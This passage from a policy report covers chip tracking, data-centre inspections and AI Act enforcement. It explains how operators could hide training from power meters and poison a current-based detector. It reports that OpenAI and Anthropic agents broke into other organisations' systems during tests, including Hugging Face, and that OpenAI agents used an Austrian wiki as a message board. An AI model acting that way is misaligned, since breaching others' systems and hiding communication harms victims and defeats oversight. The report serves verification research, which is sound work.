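where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km, but only the larger figure is certain.

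| Round trip | Certain limit | Likely limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Slow equipment or a busy network can only make the chip seem further away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It is harder to rule out China using a server in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the border, because even a reply within one millisecond could come from Chinese territory. Servers in several places would narrow down the chip's location, since it has to be within range of all of them. The method also assumes that nobody can copy the secret key out of the chip.

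Computers can send these signals to millions of chips at almost no cost, but a person has to follow up when a chip doesn't respond. If one chip in a thousand fails to respond each month because it is broken or switched off, 5.6 million chips would produce about 67,000 alerts a year, compared with 1,840 end-use checks. Officials could ignore most single failures and investigate only when many chips at one site stop responding. Location verification combined with a registry would give the bureau a much better idea of where to send its officers.

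### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, company statements and location signals.

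These options differ greatly in strength. A company's own statement adds little to what it already promised in its licence application, while a signed reply that arrives after only a short delay is hard to fake. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the sound objection that the bill's inspection option calls for "periodic" audits, which a site could see coming, when inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The bill's effect would therefore depend largely on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose.

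The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, but it was close. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) names the Act as one of three measures in the defence bill that restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them. The Act's details may have changed since the committee's version.

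Even if the mechanism applied only to newly exported chips, it would cover most computing power abroad fairly soon, because installed capacity is growing quickly. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old will always provide about 84% of it. The same growth quickly makes a census of chips out of date.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, Barnett and colleagues had also rated hardware-based location tracking as technologically immature, though they saw no technological hurdle to periodic inspections. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him in technical discussions that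 the company could implement the tracking. According to Newsroom America, the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Part of the disagreement may be about how secure the tracking must be, since a location signal that works for honest customers is much easier to build than one that withstands an expert with the chip in a laboratory.

The signals would add little to the price of a chip. Even if verification cost $50 a chip, it would add only about 0.15% to the release price of an H100. Inspections and record-keeping cost more, especially for small data centres that would have to hire someone to do them. A rule could reduce that burden by exempting owners of only a few chips, but regulators would then lose track of those chips.

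Privacy depends on how precisely the system locates chips. A company or an allied government may not want the US government to know exactly where its computers are. For most export questions, though, officials only need to know that a chip is not in a barred country, and locating it within a circle 1,500 km wide is often enough. Location signals also don't reveal what a chip is computing.

Any new way to communicate with a chip could give attackers a way in, and the harm they could do depends on what the chip can do in response. If the chip can only sign a number, a flaw might let someone fake its location, but if it also has a remote off switch, an attacker could use a flaw to shut down a hospital or a bank. Keeping the signing function separate from the off switch and letting outside experts test the design would remove much of the danger.

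Even a secure design could put off foreign customers who fear that the American government will use it to spy on them or cut them off. They are more likely to trust a mechanism if they can inspect its code and their own government runs its trusted servers. But the mechanism could also increase sales, because the bureau might approve more exports, and approve them faster, if it could confirm afterwards where the chips were. In 2025 the bureau took an average of 62 days to process licence applications of all kinds.

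The most difficult objection is that American rules don't cover every chip. Huawei's share, about 6% in 2025, will grow if buyers turn to the company to avoid tracking. A tracking system could include most of the world's advanced chips today, but that may change. Ansari warns that mechanisms built into the hardware could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, by which time chip manufacturing may be less concentrated. Registries and customer checks don't need new hardware, so governments could start with those.

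## Inspecting data centres and checking how chips were used

A registry can show inspectors which chips a data centre should hold, but those chips may still be training an undeclared model. No AI law yet provides for routine inspections to check this. Ansari found in April 2026 that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures from developers, and that none included an independent technical way to verify them. The European Commission can evaluate a model, but that doesn't show what else the developer's chips were used for. The evidence on inspections therefore comes from designs, laboratory prototypes and other fields, mainly nuclear safeguards.

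### A proposed inspection, step by step

Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit proposed that software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from data that changes if the data changes. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips match those records. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply chain, because a developer with enough untracked chips could avoid inspection.

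According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of AI chips happened as described and followed the rules. They also have to confirm that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips at one site, and inspectors want to know what it did with them over 90 days. An inspection could go as follows:

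1. The company declares its sites, its chips and what it used them for. Here it declares a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, plus experiments and customer requests that took another 10^26.
2. Inspectors confirm the declaration. They count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry, and look at electricity use and satellite images for buildings that the company left out.
3. They pick chips at random and collect the activity records.
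4. They compare these records with the declared work. A fingerprint from a given chip on a given day should match a model that the company's files place on that chip. They also compare the declared total with what the chips could have done.
5. They ask the company to explain anything that doesn't match, and they can question staff or repeat part of the computation.

Inspectors will rarely be able to tell from the totals alone whether a company has hidden a training run. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the site performed about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The company declared 2.5 × 10^26, so 6 × 10^25 is unaccounted for, which is six times the EU threshold and might be a hidden training run. But if the chips sustained only 3.5 × 10^14, the site's total was 2.7 × 10^26 and the gap shrinks to about twice the threshold. An ordinary error in estimating how hard the chips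 worked can therefore be as large as the compute needed to train a systemic-risk model, so inspectors need the sampled records to find such a run.

A company could also refuse to explain a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or that the rules could make refusal a violation in itself.

### How many chips to check

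Suppose a fraction f of all chips is in undeclared use. A chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − f of being clean, so n random chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one chip in undeclared use is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance, the inspectors need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

which is roughly 3/f when f is small. The table applies this to a hidden run on 10,000 chips.

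| Chips in the total stock | Share in the hidden run | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 29,956 |

A dangerous hidden training run doesn't have to grow as the stock of chips grows. If it stays the same size, it becomes a smaller part of the stock, and the number of checks has to rise in proportion. If the run grew along with the stock, the same number of checks would work about as well, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

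As chips get faster, inspectors need more checks to catch a training run of the same size. A run of 10^26 FLOP over a fixed number of weeks takes fewer chips each year, so its share of the chip stock falls as fast as total computing power rises, about 2.5-fold a year. If inspectors want to catch any run that produces a model with a fixed level of ability, and better algorithms cut the compute this takes threefold a year, the share falls 7.5-fold a year. Starting from 299 checks, inspectors would need about 1,900 after two years to detect a run of fixed size, and about 16,800 to detect the training of a model with fixed ability.

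Shavit estimated in 2023 that the scheme would need about 232 inspectors. If the number of checks grew 2.5-fold a year and each took as long as before, the staff would have to grow to about 3,600 in three years. Inspectors could avoid most of this growth by collecting records electronically. They could also check only training runs close to the largest so far, but then they would miss smaller runs that are still dangerous, as a relative threshold does.

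A company gains little by spreading a hidden run over many sites if inspectors sample chips at every site in proportion to its size. For example, 10 million chips might be housed in 100 data centres of 100,000 each. Checking 30 chips at each site, or 3,000 in total, gives about a 95% chance of finding a run on 10,000 chips, whether the run is in one building or spread across all of them. However, inspectors have to make 100 journeys, which probably cost more than the checks.

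The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, that their list includes every chip and that a check never misses undeclared use. If a check catches undeclared use only half the time, finding a run on 1% of the chips takes 598 checks instead of 299. If the company knows in advance which chips the inspectors will examine, it can move the hidden run to others. If the list is incomplete, no number of checks will find a run on the chips it omits.

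Inspectors must also spend time investigating false alarms. If lost files or software faults cause mismatches in 1% of records from compliant chips, 2,995 checks will produce about 30 of them.

An inspector who can see only what chips are doing during the visit has a one-in-twelve chance of arriving during a hidden run that lasts one month of the year, however many chips they examine. Shavit's saved fingerprints avoid this problem because they show what a chip was doing before the visit.

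### What works now and what needs new hardware

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing limits. The table gives the ratings for those most useful in an inspection.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to sites | How many chips are there, and which | Works now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chip-hours | Works now |
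| Power readings for a whole site | Whether a large cluster is running | Works now, as a rough check |
| Software that classifies activity | Whether chips are probably training a model | Works now if the operator cooperates |
| Signed records of what a chip ran | Which software and model were on it | Needs research and development |
| Re-running part of a training run | Whether the declared run took place | Needs research and development |
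| Tamper-resistant operation counters | How much computing a chip did | Needs research and development |

The methods that work now mostly show that chips exist, who pays for them and whether they are in use. Reliably determining what the chips computed requires methods that aren't ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the more effective mechanisms it describes need at least two years of development.

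Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, since infrared cameras can detect the heat that large ones give off. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods. An image can suggest that a building may be an undeclared data centre, but someone still has to go inside to confirm it.

With signed records, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it, as in location checks, to sign a statement of which software it is running. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but according to Ansari it did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. The H100 also has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat.

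How secure a chip must be depends on whom the inspectors distrust. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly use software tricks, which existing protections can largely block. A government could take chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of them would be implausibly expensive. Ansari worries more that a government could plant a flaw during design or manufacturing, because every chip would then have it. Ansari's proposed standard requires tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, even if nobody can make tampering impossible.

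### Measuring power and current

A power meter outside the chip is attractive because the operator can't reprogram it and existing data centres could add one. But the energy used per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. The same amount of electricity could therefore power about 25 times as many operations in one case as in another.

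They calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out, even if inspectors know which number format the declared work used. In the worst case, declared work in 16-bit numbers takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The operator fills the other 58% with 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast, and the total power use is still consistent with the declared work alone. The hidden work then equals 116% of what the whole chip could do in 16-bit numbers. That is the most the chip could fit alongside the declared work, so in this case the power reading doesn't rule out any amount of hidden work.

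This worst case combines conditions that may not all be possible at once. But the paper also constructs a schedule that hides at least 41% of capacity. With the strictest extra measures, which include re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, the most an operator could hide falls to 5.9%.

The amount of computing that fits within this margin of error grows with the site, so a margin that is tolerable today could hide a frontier training run in a few years. If the same figure held for 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, 5.9% of their capacity could perform 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks and 10^26 in about six and a half months. With a million chips, 10^26 would take about 20 days.

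Fine variations in the current reveal more about what a chip is doing than the total current does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detection program learned the current patterns of the declared work (idling and answering requests) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared work, typically after three seconds.

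This is better than earlier programs did against disguised work. Those programs learned from examples of training and inference, and identified the type of work correctly 97% to 98% of the time. Kimpson reports that detection dropped to 43% against one disguise that was not among the examples. A program that learns only from honest work doesn't need examples of cheating.

However, the program needs an uncontaminated recording to learn from. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the program completely stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms that could have alerted inspectors to the problem. The obvious test, feeding it a known example of ordinary training, didn't reveal this failure either. Inspectors would have to control the machines closely while they made the recording.

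The experiment also used only one chip and a small model, with 168 million parameters. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Someone would have to combine the signals from many chips before calling an inspector, and a frontier run's signals may be quite different from those of a small model on a single chip.

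### Recording network traffic and repeating the training

A company gains little from a hidden training run if it can't get the results out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable into and out of a data centre. The device would send hashes of the traffic to inspectors, while the company keeps the traffic itself. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes and ask the company to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. The device would also even out the timing of messages and rewrite parts of their headers, because a company could otherwise hide information in either.

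The sampling works as it does for chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a company that has misreported 0.1% of its records. As they emphasise, the number of challenges needed to detect a fixed share doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic. But a stolen or undeclared model has a fixed size, so it is a smaller share of a busier site's traffic and takes more challenges to detect.

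The design relies on inspectors watching the building closely enough to rule out a secret cable or transmitter, and it doesn't directly stop undeclared training inside the building. Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is little compared with the price of a data centre.

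Inspectors could also test a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals. An inspector starts from one saved state, repeats the training on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next saved state. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind. It allows small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Inspectors can check the training between each pair of consecutive saved states separately, so they can test many of these segments at once.

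Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal blocks. If at least 10% of the blocks are false, inspectors who repeat 29 blocks at random have a 95% chance of including a false one. This takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about eight days on 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and developers save no more states than before, the computation inspectors must repeat also grows fivefold a year.

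A cryptographic proof could in theory show that a run took place as described without anyone repeating it. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a less demanding way to audit training, describes such proofs as still needing too much computation for routine use with large models. Neither a proof nor a repeat of the run would show that the developer did nothing else, so inspectors also have to account for the rest of the company's chips.

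People may be easier to check than chips, because a large hidden run needs engineers. Baker and colleagues list six possible layers of verification. Three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, and the other three use features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

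Site visits, billing records and protected whistleblowers seem good enough to start with for a regulator checking companies in its own country, because a company that faked its records would have to involve many employees and risk prosecution. These methods are much weaker against a government that controls the site, the records and the courts.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2026) aims to detect within a month the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb.

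An AI inspectorate could likewise aim to detect any undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP before it finishes. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips took about 29 days to complete one, so a monthly check might just catch it. A million chips of the same speed would finish in about three days, so only continuous monitoring would be fast enough. The inspectorate would also need to revise the 10^26 threshold often, because the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb has changed little.

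The IAEA carried out over 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. It also reported that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under its safeguards were still increasing, and its head of safeguards expects the workload to keep growing. But *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides for zero nominal growth. The 2026 regular budget of €442.1 million has to pay for all of the agency's regular work. The IAEA acknowledges in an undated leaflet that money for safeguards has not kept pace with demand.

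The number of AI data centres looks manageable for inspectors. Epoch AI tracks 86 data centres that hold almost half of the world's AI compute, and the IAEA already works at 15 times as many places. The growth of AI computing power is a greater problem. If the IAEA's 3,000 yearly activities had to grow as fast, they would reach about 47,000 in three years. An inspectorate on a flat budget would have to rely on automatic records for most of the increase.

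The IAEA has coped partly by changing how it chooses where to inspect. It used to plan inspections mainly by type of facility, so similar plants in different countries received similar treatment. Since 2001 it has put more emphasis on the "State as a whole" (IAEA, 2022). Planners use everything they know about a country to decide where inspections are most useful. By the end of 2019, the agency had plans tailored to 131 individual states, which held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2020).

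AI inspectors could likewise visit a developer less often if its records always match and more often if they have unexplained gaps. Inspectors should still choose some sites at random, because otherwise a company could earn a good record at the sites it expects them to visit and hide a training run elsewhere.

The comparison with the nuclear system has limits. Detectors at a border can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a smuggled AI chip looks like any other electronics. A stolen model is even harder to contain because a thief can copy it. Ansari adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

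Inspection also works only where governments let inspectors in. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Iran was one of them, but the IAEA's director general told its board (2026) that the agency had stopped all field verification there in February 2026. A later IAEA board resolution (2026) noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, while the goal for highly enriched uranium is to verify it every month. An AI treaty with an excellent sampling plan could fail in the same way if a government kept inspectors out.

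### Treaties based on compute

Several proposals for international agreements depend on inspections like these. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an International AI Agency that would set common safeguards, monitor whether countries follow them and eventually try out data centre inspections. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI. The agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

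Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would prevent training runs above an agreed amount of compute. Chips would have built-in limits on the operations they could perform, governments would license their use and cap production, and a worldwide registry would track them. Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler halt, in which countries stop making new AI chips. Rival governments could check compliance fairly easily, because advanced chip factories are large, fragile and few. But existing chips would stay in use. Developers could keep getting more out of them through better algorithms, and each year of delay before a ban would leave developers with more chips.

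The main argument for verification is that governments won't restrain themselves if they suspect their rivals are cheating. Baker and colleagues argue that even hostile states can cooperate against a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but perhaps only if they can check on each other. Baker and colleagues add that with such checks the United States might allow more chip exports, a benefit that location checks could also bring.

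Belfield adds that the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. Access to chips is therefore a strong incentive to join the agreement, at least until countries outside it can make good chips themselves.

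One argument against relying on data centre inspections is that developers may not need a large data centre to train a model. They have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold, and it isn't clear whether the method will work for frontier models. If it does, inspectors would have to monitor many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may already be hard to justify exempting data centres with hundreds or a few thousand chips.

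A developer could also split a run between cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Ansari also quotes a sceptic, Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's computers. Mueller's argument overstates the problem for now, because the largest runs still need enormous numbers of closely connected chips. It will become more persuasive if runs come to need fewer chips or less close connections between them.

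Stronger controls give more power to whoever operates them. If chips needed a regular licence to keep working, the licensing authority could switch off another country's computers. Some proposals would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a design in detail. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose trade secrets and hinder innovation. Inspectors can confirm that a model stayed below a compute limit even if nobody knows whether the limit was low enough to be safe.

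These objections are strongest against a treaty meant to stop all secret training. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans to halt or restrict dangerous AI work, and most relied on at least one technology that had no working prototype. An agreement between governments to open large, declared data centres to each other's inspectors is far less ambitious and could begin with visits, chip counts and power readings. It would make secret training in those buildings riskier, but it would not prove that a rival has no other sites.

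Companies and governments can test how well the newer methods work before there is a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. A developer could volunteer a single data centre and let one team hide a training run there while another looks for it. That would give a detection rate for thousands of chips running real models, which the experiments on single chips can't provide.

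## Staff, money and penalties behind enforcement

Most of those inspections would need new laws or treaties, but the European Commission can already demand a developer's records and test its models. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier developers, while the federal government relies on voluntary promises and on laws that apply to every business. How much these authorities can achieve depends on how many staff they have and how much a company expects to lose by breaking the rules.

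### The EU's powers, from questions to fines

The Commission's mildest power is to ask for documents and information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company first. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it covers and a deadline. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. An incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

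The European Commission can also evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials may ask for all the access that the developer's employees have, including the source code, the parameters, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. They can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off any logging that would show it what they were testing. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators in late 2025 had only the access that customers have.

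When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, and a stricter rule might leave few candidates.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, so the number of evaluations its staff can carry out limits how often it can use this power. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider first, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, and it can make any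 commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep its model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model, or ignored an order. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

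These proceedings may outlast the model they concern, because developers replace models within months. But the Commission can still fine a provider that has withdrawn its model. It has five years from the end of the breach to do so, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

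A fine is the last step in the Act's procedure, but a sales ban can cost a company more. If a company earns a quarter of its revenue from selling one model in the EU, a three-month ban on that model would cost it about 6% of its annual revenue, twice the maximum fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Some reports, including *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), give the date as 1 September. That is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner,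 told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date probably comes from a press briefing on 1 September, described in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), at which the Commission confirmed the requests.

Euractiv's account suggests that most of the more than 30 companies mentioned in many headlines received questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way their models are used after release.

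Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency dpa-AFX also reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies.

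*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still using only the first of its powers, and had announced no compulsory evaluation, order or fine. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urges the Commission to use its other powers if the answers are unsatisfactory, and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their compute and test results.

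The inquiry may also fail on legal grounds. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it doesn't, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test takes place in the real world once a model is inside another company's computers. The companies would probably reply that they never meant to run such a test. The argument for exemption is weaker for models already on sale, because providers must manage a systemic-risk model's dangers throughout its life.

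A late incident report might be easier to punish. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites an account in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the incident was serious enough for the reporting duty to apply, the Commission could show undue delay mainly by comparing the date OpenAI learned of it with the date OpenAI reported it.

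Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned a much stronger power on 11 September, when he told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Companies would take the threat more seriously if the Commission had already completed a compulsory evaluation, because that would show it could gather the evidence to justify a recall.

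### Enforcement in the United States

American states have fewer enforcement options than the Commission. California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is also Illinois's limit for a first violation. None of the three state laws gives officials the right to test models, so states must rely on what the developer, its auditor or a whistleblower reveals.

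The federal government has had no compulsory scheme for frontier models since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. The framework it introduced in June 2026 and the White House agreement on external auditors are both voluntary, so officials can't fine a company merely for leaving either one or missing its deadlines.

Export rules could in principle give the federal government more control over models. The abandoned January 2025 framework covered the parameters of advanced models as well as chips. Even without that framework, the government has found ways to cut off access to a model. Cornelißen cites American blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly European businesses can lose a model they depend on. Such a block can limit who uses a model, but it gives officials no information about how the developer tested it.

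Congress has several proposals for a compulsory scheme, including the bill on outside reviews that OpenAI has endorsed. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The next Congress may be more receptive. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres.

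Meanwhile, authorities are using general law. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry, CBS News reported in October 2026. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands resemble the EU's requests for information, but the FTC has no rules written for frontier models to judge the answers against.

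California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. KQED found that the state's frontier AI law had not required OpenAI to report the attack. A general duty to take reasonable care can cover harm that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote a specialised law, and it applies whether a model took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

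General law usually applies only after someone has been harmed or misled, and a large case can occupy a team of lawyers for years. A court case can force a company to disclose internal documents, but it covers one company and one set of events. General law therefore works best as a backstop and does little to help officials find a dangerous model before an accident.

### Who does the work

The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The two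 numbers probably describe the same unit and differ because of vacancies or counting methods.

Even the higher figure is small for the task. It is about a seventh of the number of enforcement positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is overstretched.

The AI Office also enforces the ban on certain harmful uses of AI and the new rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties cover systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Staff also have to read the reports sent through the office's complaint and whistleblower tools, which could reveal breaches that no review would find.

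Other authorities differ in how they get their money and in what they can do when a developer refuses to cooperate.

| Authority | Source of funds | If a developer refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU budget | The Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | The institute can't test the model |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Federal budget | The center can't test the model |
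| California's emergency office and attorney general | State budget | The attorney general can sue if the refusal breaks a reporting duty |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Charge on large developers, for administering the law | The state can seek penalties if the refusal breaks a reporting or audit duty |

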